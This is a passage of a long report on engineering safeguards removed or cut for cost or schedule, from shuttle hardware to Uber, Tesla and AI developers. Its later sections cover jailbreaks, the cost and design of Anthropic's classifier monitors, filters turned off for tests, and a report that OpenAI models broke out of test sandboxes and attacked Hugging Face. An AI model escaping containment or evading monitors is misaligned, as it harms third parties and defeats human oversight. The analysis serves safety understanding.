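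NASA did this kind of check before flying the shuttle without two long foam ramps on its external fuel tank. Designers had added the ramps late in development to shield pipes and a cable tray from the airflow, because they lacked the computers and wind tunnels to work out the forces. The ramps later became a hazard. Harwood (2006) reports in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that a one-pound piece of ramp foam broke off in July 2005, on the first flight after the Columbia accident.

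Shuttle program manager Wayne Hale decided to remove the ramps based on computer modeling, before the wind tunnel tests were complete. The tests then confirmed that the tank had the required safety factor of 1.4. Engineers also concluded that the changed airflow would not put unusual loads on the foam around 37 nearby metal fittings. The removal looks sound because the engineers could show that the tank no longer needed the ramps, had seen the harm the ramps could do, and checked the neighboring parts.

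NASA had been less thorough in the 1990s, when it was making many changes to the shuttle at once so that it could lift parts of the future space station. It originally planned to gain 13,000 pounds of lift for about $535 million. In 1995, GAO's *Space Shuttle* recommended that NASA do more to understand how the changes would work together. The report said that NASA planned to defer some recertification, skip full integration testing of the propulsion system, and rely on tanking tests, component tests and analysis. The changes would all fly together for the first time on the first launch of station components.

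### Reviewers who report and reviewers who refuse

Outside reviewers differ most in what they can do when a project disagrees with them:

| Reviewer | Formal power | What it achieved | Where managers went ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office | Publish findings and recommendations | The F-35 program reconsidered a coolant valve after a test fire | The program removed fire protection that DOT&E wanted to keep |
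| FAA, the US aviation regulator | Refuse approval or ground an aircraft | It kept the 737 MAX grounded until Boeing had changed MCAS | FAA managers reversed their engineers' ruling on the 787's foil |
| NASA's technical authority | Set safety requirements and withhold a signature | It put two votes against a shuttle launch on the record | NASA's Administrator approved the launch |

DOT&E could not make the F-35 program keep a fuse, but it could run live-fire tests on the aircraft and publish the results. The fire in testing did more to persuade the program than several years of recommendations had. Reporting is a slow way to protect a safeguard, but it gives Congress and the public a record independent of the program.

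The FAA has far more power, but using it late is disruptive. An early refusal requires only some redrawing, but one that comes after the wings are built, as with the 787, may delay deliveries by months. This favors manufacturers who build before seeking approval. The agency's managers can also overrule its engineers, as they did a week after the engineers rejected the removal of the 787's foil. With the 737 MAX, the FAA used its strongest power, grounding the aircraft, only after two crashes.

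### NASA's technical authority

Before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA's programs paid for the safety staff who checked them. A program could limit scrutiny by limiting the safety work it paid for, and the staff had a reason to go along with the program. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) blamed the "silence of Program-level safety processes" for undermining oversight.

NASA had received similar advice before. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission recommended that a new safety panel include someone from the agency's safety organization. GAO found that the panel NASA set up in January 1987 had no such member, although someone from the safety office attended on an ad hoc basis.

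After the Columbia accident, NASA gave the chief engineer an independent technical authority over safety requirements. He delegated it to individual experts, each responsible for a system such as the orbiter or for an engineering discipline. They did not report to program managers and were funded from a separate pool at headquarters. They had the same authority as a program manager on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements.

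In 2006, Administrator Michael Griffin moved this authority into the regular engineering departments at NASA's centers. Before a flight, his version requires the technical authority to certify that the requirements are strict enough for safe operation, the program manager to certify that the vehicle meets them, and the safety office to certify that the manager has complied. The program manager can spend money and change the mission but may not relax a safety requirement.

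That June, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese voted against launching the shuttle Discovery. They were worried about the foam around the metal fittings, which had stayed on the tank when NASA removed the long ramps. The heaviest piece known to have broken off there weighed 0.09 pounds, but modeling suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst place at the worst time, cause catastrophic damage. A new design had failed in the wind tunnel.

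NASA's engineers classified catastrophic damage from this foam as "probable" over about 100 flights. If "probable" means at least an even chance, the risk was at least 0.7 percent per flight, or about 11 percent over the roughly 17 flights NASA still planned. Harwood reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category.

Griffin disagreed with the classification and accepted the risk. He argued that foam damage would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, and that the crew could then repair the damage or wait in the space station for a rescue. O'Connor and Scolese agreed that the crew was not in direct danger. Each added a handwritten note to the flight certificate saying that he was "no-go" but did not object to the launch. In a joint statement released by NASA (2006), they said that the agency should redesign the foam before flying. Neither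 appealed. An appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had already attended the review.

The rescue plan was weaker than it sounded because the rescue shuttle, Atlantis, would have faced the same foam hazard as the shuttle it was meant to rescue. NASA had no time to change the foam. O'Connor acknowledged that launching Atlantis would be a difficult decision, though Russian Soyuz capsules could have brought some of the crew home.

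Discovery flew that July and returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence about a risk of this size. Although the technical authority did not stop the launch, it made sure that the person who accepted the risk had heard the objections first and had to defend his decision in public, which was a real improvement on Columbia's last flight.

Naming the person who accepts a risk makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't remove that person's interest in the schedule. Griffin had to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and he gave that deadline as a reason to fly. The military standard has a similar weakness, since it allows an official to accept remaining risks within the program's own risk management process.

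A separate budget also has limits, because an engineer who is independent of a project can still want what the whole agency wants. In 2024, two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had so much trouble that they came home in a SpaceX capsule. Independent investigators found that NASA's wish to keep two companies able to fly crews had influenced its judgment of Starliner's risks, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA announced that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2025 annual report listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges.

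### The Space Shuttle's drag parachute

The shuttle orbiter landed as a glider at 180 to 225 knots (210 to 260 mph). Early designs included a drag parachute to slow it on the runway, but NASA deleted the parachute in the 1970s, so the orbiter had to stop on its wheel brakes. NASA first used a drag parachute on the orbiter in 1992.

Accounts differ on why NASA deleted the shuttle's drag parachute. According to AmericaSpace's *Stopping the Shuttle* (2021), NASA planned to use it on the first four test flights but dropped it in 1974 because the dry lakebed at Edwards Air Force Base in California had plenty of room to stop. Lowry (2013), in *Space Shuttle Orbiter Drag Chute Summary*, wrote that NASA deleted it early from the preliminary design to save weight. These accounts are compatible, since NASA could have wanted to save weight and thought the lakebed made the parachute unnecessary. But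 both were written decades later, so the motive is less certain than in the F-35's case. Because the deletion came early, it is also a borderline case of late removal, like Orion's.

Leaving out the parachute was sensible for test flights at Edwards, because the lakebed remained as a good layer of protection. In 1984, NASA began landing shuttles at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, on a concrete runway 300 feet wide. The reason for leaving out the parachute no longer applied there, but the orbiter still didn't have one.

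In April 1985, Discovery landed at Kennedy in a crosswind. Its commander had to brake harder on the right to stay on the centerline, and the right-hand brakes locked and a tire burst. The orbiter had almost stopped, so nobody was hurt, but astronaut Don Williams thought debris could have punctured another tire or started a fire. NASA suspended landings at Kennedy for the rest of the year while it improved the tires and brakes.

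The Challenger accident of January 1986 reopened the question of a drag parachute, although the accident was unrelated to landing. The presidential commission recommended making landings safer, and astronaut John Young argued for better steering, better brakes and a drag parachute. NASA began a parachute study that October. According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, simulator tests had shown by mid-1987 that a parachute could shorten the landing roll, improve handling and reduce the load on the tires and brakes, but the agency had not decided to install one.

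NASA was also pursuing other ways to stop the orbiter. Thicker brake parts would raise the brakes' energy capacity by about 18 percent, and new carbon brakes by about 55 percent. A barrier near the end of the runway was meant to catch a 260,000-pound orbiter at up to 100 knots. A parachute had the advantage of working early in the landing roll, when the orbiter was moving fastest.

#### Adding it late

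Fitting the parachute to an orbiter that was already flying required wind tunnel tests, numerical simulations, simulations with pilots and full-scale trials, according to *Space Shuttle Orbital Drag Parachute Design*. For the trials, NASA mounted the parachute compartment on a B-52 bomber and strengthened the bomber's tail to take the load. NASA's *Space Shuttle Drag Chute Tests Set to Begin at Ames-Dryden* (1990) announced eight test landings at up to 200 knots. The B-52's tires could not withstand higher speeds, so the trials did not cover the orbiter's fastest landings.

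In January 1991, NASA added $33.3 million to the contract for Endeavour, the orbiter then under construction, to design, build and install the parachute. Space News Roundup (1991) put the whole contract at $1.8 billion, so the parachute accounted for a little under 2 percent. The $33.3 million does not include refitting the other three orbiters, which presumably cost less per vehicle because the design work was done. We also don't know how much of the $33.3 million NASA would have saved by keeping the parachute in 1974, since it would have had to pay for some design and testing then too.

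Endeavour first used the parachute on May 16, 1992. When the pilot gave the command, a small door under the tail fin blew off and a mortar fired out a 9-foot pilot parachute, which pulled out the 40-foot main one. A line held the main parachute partly closed for 3.5 seconds to soften the jolt. The crew released it at 60 knots so it would not damage the engine nozzles as it fell.

Commander Dan Brandenstein let the parachute slow Endeavour to about 100 knots before he gradually applied the brakes. The energy brakes must absorb rises with the square of the speed, so they absorb about half as much when braking from 100 knots as from 140.

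The parachute also pulled the orbiter sideways on two flights later in 1992, once by about 15 feet. That was acceptable on a wide runway but more worrying on the narrower emergency runways overseas.

In October 1998, the 11-pound door of Discovery's drag parachute compartment fell off during launch and hit a main engine. Nobody could tell whether the parachute was intact or might open by itself. Flight director Linda Ham said in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Cautions Shuttle on Drag Chute* that if it opened less than about 150 feet above the runway and the crew couldn't release it, the orbiter would probably hit hard enough to break. NASA told the pilot to keep his hands by the release switches, and Discovery landed safely without using the parachute.

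By the shuttle's retirement in 2011, orbiters had made 86 landings with the parachute. It is hard to say how many accidents it prevented, if any, because NASA improved the brakes, tires and steering over the same period. The shuttle had made 45 landings without it before May 1992 and lost no crew on the runway. That record is compatible with a risk as high as about 6 percent per landing, and many of those landings were on the lakebed, which left more room for error.

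NASA's decision to leave out the shuttle's parachute was easier to defend than its delay in reversing that decision. The reason for leaving it out depended on where the shuttle landed, and nobody seems to have arranged for the decision to expire when the landing site changed. It took a burst tire, an unrelated disaster and an influential astronaut to get the parachute back, 18 years after NASA dropped it. The F-22's automatic oxygen backup took about as long to restore.

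### How far to trust the known cases

Removals that lead to accidents are much more likely to become known than harmless ones. Suppose companies make 1,000 late removals, and 50 of them lead to an accident. Investigators identify the missing part in 40 of those accidents, and about 10 of the 950 harmless removals become public for some other reason. Anyone who studied only the roughly 50 known removals would conclude that 80 percent of removals lead to accidents, when the true figure is 5 percent.

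Investigators also look for deleted parts, and they will find some by chance. If 30 percent of aircraft have lost a safeguard during development, about 30 percent of crashed aircraft will have lost one even if the removals made no difference to safety. People can also assume a connection too early, as when they linked the F-22's crash in Alaska to the oxygen system before anyone had recovered the data recorder. Showing that removals cause accidents in general would require comparing accident rates between similar products with and without removals.

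The average removal is probably safer than the known cases suggest, but we can't assume so, because the known cases can also leave out dangerous removals. An inquiry that blames the pilot or the weather may never examine what the designers took out, and a removal can be a bad risk without ever causing an accident. The 787's fasteners may be an example.

The cases also come more often from American government programs, because auditors and test offices publish reports on them. We know about the F-35's valve because DOT&E reported on it repeatedly. Tesla's missing control unit became public through two employees and some internal messages, and a similar decision at a company whose employees didn't talk would probably have stayed private. Even the removal of the shuttle's foam ramps, which was a sound decision, got attention mainly because foam had already destroyed Columbia.

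Counts of design changes do not correct for this. GAO's *NASA's Major Changes to Flight Hardware* recorded 56 changes to the shuttle, at an estimated total cost of about $2.4 billion. NASA began 31 of them before the Challenger accident and 25 after it. The main justifications included obsolete parts, expensive repairs, reliability and safety. The timing suggests that NASA did not need a disaster to start improving the shuttle, but the total does not separate restored safeguards from other upgrades, and it does not count removals that were never reversed. MacKenzie and Burgess's study of satellite weights left out most deleted boxes.

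A fairer sample would start from a complete list of removals, compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. Orion's engineers made such a list for their zero base vehicle in 2007, but NASA later redesigned the capsule, so even that list can't show which of the missing parts the crew would have needed.

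## Have self-driving cars and language models lost safeguards to cost or speed?

Uber and Tesla both removed safeguards from cars that can drive themselves at least some of the time. Uber turned off the carmaker's emergency braking in its test cars and withdrew the second human observer. Tesla stopped fitting radar and then ultrasonic sensors. Cost or speed motivated some of these decisions, but not all. For language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, the clearest published figures show what a safeguard costs to run. They come from a developer that made an expensive safeguard cheaper instead of removing it.

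### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own self-driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and the company's decisions. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes three layers of protection that were missing or weak:

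| Layer | What Uber did | Reason given | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Disabled them whenever the computer was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | Kept them on |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed it by one second, and ruled out hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | False alarms could cause violent, needless braking | Ended the delay and allowed braking to soften a crash |
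| A second person in the car | Went from two operators to one in the fall of 2017 | A new tablet made the work simpler, and Uber could run more cars | Went back to two |

Of the three reasons, only the one for withdrawing the second operator concerns speed or resources, and the other two are technical. Uber and Volvo gave these reasons to investigators after a death, so their accounts are weaker evidence than memos written when the decisions were made would be.

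The last six seconds show how the layers failed together:

1. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software labeled her a vehicle.
2. The software then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". It discarded her earlier positions at every switch, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognized that a collision was imminent and began its one-second delay.
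4. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and started to plan a gentle slowdown.
5. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo's braking system would probably have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car that hit her was also traveling at 43 to 45 mph, while Volvo's system was designed to respond to pedestrians at up to 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the scenario with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

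Uber had a genuine technical reason for turning the system off, but the problem was solvable. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, its engineers had moved their own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. They could presumably have done this earlier if Uber had been willing to spend the time. This is an inference, because the NTSB did not find that Uber had considered how long the work would take.

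The one-second delay probably made only a small difference to the impact speed, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking immediately under that limit, the car would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the car would have slowed to about 27 mph in the same 1.2 seconds. Recognizing her sooner would have helped much more. In Uber's simulation, its software from September 2018 identified her 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and stopped the car in time.

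Uber feared false alarms but reported no increase in them after it ended the delay. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the lack of an increase does not prove that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

#### The second operator

Volvo's braking was off and Uber's own was restricted, so Uber was relying on one operator to watch the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond to the pedestrian. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

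A second operator would have been an imperfect backup, because their job was to record events on a laptop. If both operators had looked away a third of the time, independently, nobody would have been watching the road about 11 percent of the time. But having a colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder for the first operator to watch television.

Uber had reason to know that operators might not pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, although it seldom reviewed the videos from its in-car cameras. Watching a reliable system is boring, and this operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

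Withdrawing the second operator best fits the definition of late removal, because Uber's agreed testing procedure included two operators and withdrawing one let the company run more cars. Volvo's braking was a safeguard disabled in use, because it still worked when a person was driving. The NTSB did not report that Uber's software had ever braked without the delay, so immediate emergency braking is best classed as never fitted.

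As on the F-22, each decision looked more reasonable if the other safeguards worked. Uber had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads, so it is unclear who would have considered the three decisions together. Uber created a separate safety department after the crash.

### Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors

Tesla removed sensors from cars it was selling to the public. In May 2021 it announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar, the electric-car news site Electrek reported. The larger Model S and Model X followed in 2022, according to Tesla. In October 2022 the company said it would also drop ultrasonic sensors, which detect objects within a few meters and are useful mainly for parking.

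Tesla argued that roads are designed for people, who drive by sight, so a car with cameras and good enough software should be able to drive the same way. It also believed that radar data could "pollute" the system, as Electrek (2022) put it. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek around the time Tesla removed radar that cameras combined with a very high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed.

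This is a version of the argument that an extra part can cause new failures. An invented example shows when it holds. Suppose a car's cameras miss 1 hazard in 1,000 in clear weather and brake needlessly once in 10,000 miles, while its radar misses 1 hazard in 50 and brakes needlessly once in 1,000 miles. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, and they fail independently, adding the radar makes needless braking 11 times as frequent and catches about one more hazard in every 1,000. In blinding glare, however, the cameras might miss 100 hazards in 1,000, and the radar would catch 98 of those. A poor radar that is a nuisance on most days can therefore still be very valuable on the few days when the cameras do badly.

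Former employees gave another motive. Radar was expensive, and Musk wanted to cut costs during supply chain problems, according to Just Auto's account of a Washington Post investigation. Some engineers were "aghast" and asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of removing radar. They warned that cars without it would be prone to basic perception errors, but Musk overruled them, CarExpert reported. These accounts appeared two years after the decision, and some came from anonymous sources. Musk gave his technical explanation at the time, but he had an interest in giving one. Both motives could be real. Later in 2021, Tesla left out a steering control unit because of a chip shortage, which makes the supply explanation more believable.

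#### Was radar a safeguard?

Tesla removed radar, which was one way of performing a safety function, but kept the function. When the US regulator stopped listing some safety features for the new cars, Jake Fisher of the testing organization Consumer Reports said that carmakers very rarely remove such features during a production run. Musk replied that the features were still active, and that the regulator automatically removes its check marks from cars with new hardware until it has retested them, according to Electrek (2021).

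The cars temporarily lost some abilities. Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 mph on cars without radar and took about a year to lift that limit. Dropping the ultrasonic sensors also made some features unavailable for a while (Thubron, *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*). In both cases Tesla removed the hardware before software could fully replace it, so early buyers had to wait for some functions.

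Tesla said that its camera-only cars did at least as well on active safety as those with radar. The claim has some independent support, since the Model Y received the highest score for safety assistance from ANCAP, the Australasian crash-testing program, in 2022, according to WhichCar's *Tesla*. That score is good evidence about the situations in the test, but weak evidence about driving into a low sun or a dust cloud, where a second kind of sensor should help most.

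#### The investigation of crashes in poor visibility

When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. This "degradation detection" and the driver are part of the protection that remains without radar. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has been investigating how well the software works in cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise.

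NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or dust, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began working on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thought that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA,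 2026).

These findings are good evidence that the remaining layer has been weak. They don't show that radar would have prevented the crashes, because the agency did not compare cars that use radar with cars that don't. Radar also didn't prevent every kind of collision. In 2021, when most Teslas on the road must still have had radar, US regulators began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles.

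Whether removing radar was worthwhile depends on the money saved as well as the number of crashes. Suppose radar costs $100 per car and we value a life at $10 million. Leaving it out of 3.2 million cars saves $320 million, so by this crude standard the removal breaks even at 32 extra deaths over the cars' lifetimes. Only one death is known, far fewer than 32, but the investigation covers only crashes in poor visibility with FSD in use, and there may be other deaths that nobody has identified.

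More recent reports need similar care. Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) that Tesla's driver assistance had been on in three more fatal US crashes, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about the crashes. Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD).

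In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, but that they had not confirmed it was active. If his account is right, the systems that monitor the driver and the road both failed. NHTSA has also been investigating since October 2025 whether FSD runs red lights and drives in the wrong lane, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. Radar would do little to prevent either of those errors.

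Tesla later began fitting a high-resolution radar to some cars, InsideEVs reported in *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. In March 2026, however, NHTSA still described FSD as relying only on cameras, so this was not a full reversal. The agency's investigation also includes Model S and Model X cars from as early as 2016, which were built with radar. Radar was therefore a late removal in new cars, while in older ones FSD no longer uses the radar already installed.

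### What a language model's filter costs

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around the training with methods known as jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore uses classifiers as a second safeguard. These are AI models that read a conversation and block it if it appears dangerous.

A filter uses extra computing capacity because it has to process text that the main model is also processing or generating. It can also delay the answer. The user waits longer for the first word if the filter checks the request first, and sees nothing until the check is over if it checks the finished answer. The filter also refuses some harmless requests because they look dangerous.

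Anthropic published figures for two of these drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The filters added 23.7 percent to the computing used to run the model, even though Anthropic had based them on a smaller model to save capacity. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percent. Both figures were the lowest among the alternatives Anthropic compared.

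A company whose computers are all busy could serve about 19 percent fewer conversations with such a filter than without it, which is a strong incentive to drop the filter when demand is high. The increase in refusals is small, at about 19 of the 5,000 conversations if it is in percentage points. At that rate, if a service handled a million conversations a day and 10 of them were truly dangerous, the filter would refuse about 3,800 harmless conversations to stop at most 10 dangerous ones. Filters are therefore exposed to removal in the same way as fire extinguishers, because the company would hear complaints from some of the 3,800 and would probably never learn what the other 10 might have led to.

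### Making the filter cheaper

Anthropic's next version checked some conversations more closely than others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while processing the text, so it adds very little computation. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, the second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier that evaluates the request and the answer together.

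In an invented example, the first stage adds 1 percent to the computing bill. The second would add 25 percent if it checked every conversation, but it checks only 4 percent of them, so the total is 1 + 0.04 × 25 = 2 percent. However, the second stage can't catch dangerous conversations that the first one misses. If the first catches 99 percent of dangerous conversations and the second catches 95 percent of those it checks, the pair catches about 94 percent, slightly less than the second would catch alone. Engineers can reduce this loss by setting the first stage to err toward flagging conversations, since the second can clear most of the false alarms.

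Anthropic compared the new system with three others, including its own version of the previous generation. Testers attacked each one, and Anthropic counted the serious weaknesses they found per thousand attempts. The new system had the fewest and needed the least computing. Anthropic described its refusal rate on real users' conversations only as "acceptable". Anthropic was testing its own product, and the count leaves out any weaknesses the testers missed. Still, by these measures, the company did not have to give up protection to reduce computing.

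A cheaper filter is also easier to defend when budgets are tight. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, and the filter might prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the filter adds 23.7 percent to running costs, or $237 million a year, it has to prevent at least one such disaster about every 420 years to pay for itself. If it adds 2 percent, it has to prevent only one every 5,000 years. A skeptical manager might doubt that the filter would meet the first threshold but accept that it would meet the second. F-35 engineers had less room to shrink their safeguard, because a two-pound valve is already light.

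Anthropic's figures show why a developer might want to remove a filter, but they are not evidence that any developer has removed one for that reason.

### Classifying a missing filter

The late removal of a safeguard from a language model would be hard for customers and other outsiders to spot, because they can't see that anything is missing. Removing a part from an aircraft means changing drawings and perhaps tools, whereas a developer may be able to turn off a filter by changing a setting, for one customer or for one busy hour. Turning the filter back on can be just as quick, so its removal need not last 18 years, as the removal of the shuttle's parachute did.

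When a model causes harm and a safeguard was missing, there are at least four possible explanations, and each would leave different records:

| What happened | Hypothetical example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Removed under pressure | A company turns off a working filter to free up computers | A decision that mentions cost, speed or a deadline |
| Turned off for a test | Evaluators remove the filter to see what the model can do without it | A test plan written beforehand, with the filter still on for customers |
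| Misconfigured | Staff believe that a test computer is cut off from the internet, but it is not | Settings that differ from the approved plan |
| Never fitted | Nobody built a monitor for a new kind of task | No monitor in any earlier plan or version |

Only the first is a late removal in the strict sense. Turning a filter off for a test can be good practice, since it shows what would happen if the filter failed. But the test then depends on other barriers, such as keeping the model away from outside computers. If someone has set those up wrongly, the test can cause the harm it was meant to measure. Blaming such an accident on cost-cutting would be misleading unless records show that the company skipped a check on the barriers to save time or money.

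## Have AI developers cut safety tests and commitments to meet release dates?

AI developers have probably cut safety tests to meet release dates, but most of the evidence comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. The evidence that developers have loosened safety commitments is stronger, because OpenAI and Anthropic published the changes themselves. But in 2026, for safety reasons, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a finished model, and Anthropic postponed its next model.

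### The evidence for cuts

| Year | What happened | Type of event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | OpenAI did not give a safety team the computing power it had promised | Never fitted | Unnamed sources |
| 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week | A test that was cut | Unnamed employees, with the timing confirmed by OpenAI |
| 2025 | OpenAI gave testers days instead of months | A test that was cut | Unnamed sources, with shorter tests confirmed by OpenAI |
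| 2025 | Google and OpenAI released models without safety reports | A missing record | Public release dates |
| 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival took more risk | A loosened commitment | OpenAI's published policy |
| 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Removed from the agreed rules | Anthropic's published policy |
| 2026 | OpenAI did not add security measures that employees had asked for | Never fitted | Unnamed employees and their emails |

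#### Shortened tests

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week because its leaders had already chosen a May launch date. Employees said the company planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI representative acknowledged that the schedule was tight but said a week was long enough, and the company denied cutting corners.

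The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had spent six months testing GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that they discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

This defense depends on how much faster automated testing is. If testers need 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, with the same chance of finding it each day, six months of testing would find it about 95 percent of the time and one week only 11 percent. If automation made the testers ten times faster, one week would find it 69 percent of the time. Testing would have to be about 26 times faster for one week to match six months. A speedup that large is plausible for a test made up of thousands of set questions,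 but less so for a tester who has to invent new ways to misuse the model.

The most recent report has better evidence. In September 2026, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

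The newspaper saw the employees' messages, which date from before the attack, so evidence of the warning does not depend on anyone's memory. It's less clear whether reporters also saw the executives' answer. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took security concerns seriously but recognized "a need to move faster" on security. OpenAI's later changes support the two employees' warning. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the attack had shown why it should not rely on sandboxes (closed computing environments) alone. It now monitors its most advanced models whenever employees use them with tools.

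Better monitoring might not have stopped the attack, since someone would still have had to notice an alert and act on it. But this is the OpenAI case in which a release date is most clearly the stated reason for going without a safeguard.

#### The promised computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported that the team never got it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

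OpenAI's pledge resembles a weight reserve that a project announces but never lets its safety engineers use. Even if the company had kept the pledge, safety research might have ended up with a small share of its computing capacity. If that capacity doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 total would be only 1.25 percent of the total four years later.

#### Changed commitments

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, sets out the safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

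Those conditions make the clause easier to defend than a general right to match the least careful competitor. But the people who decide whether OpenAI has met them also have a product to sell. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

Anthropic's change went further. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones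 will set the pace of AI development.

Of the seven events, this one comes closest to a late removal in the strict sense, because Anthropic took a safeguard out of the agreed rules, citing competition. The decision was made openly, like the one to remove the F-35's coolant valve. The argument for it is a version of the claim that delay itself reduces safety. It holds only if Anthropic would use its place at the front to reduce the total risk by more than a pause would, and nobody has measured either effect.

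Late or missing safety reports are weaker evidence that developers cut tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, some weeks later. The company said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying the model was not one of its most advanced. A late or missing report doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test, but it means outsiders can't use it to check the testing before people start using the model.

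### What the companies held back in 2026

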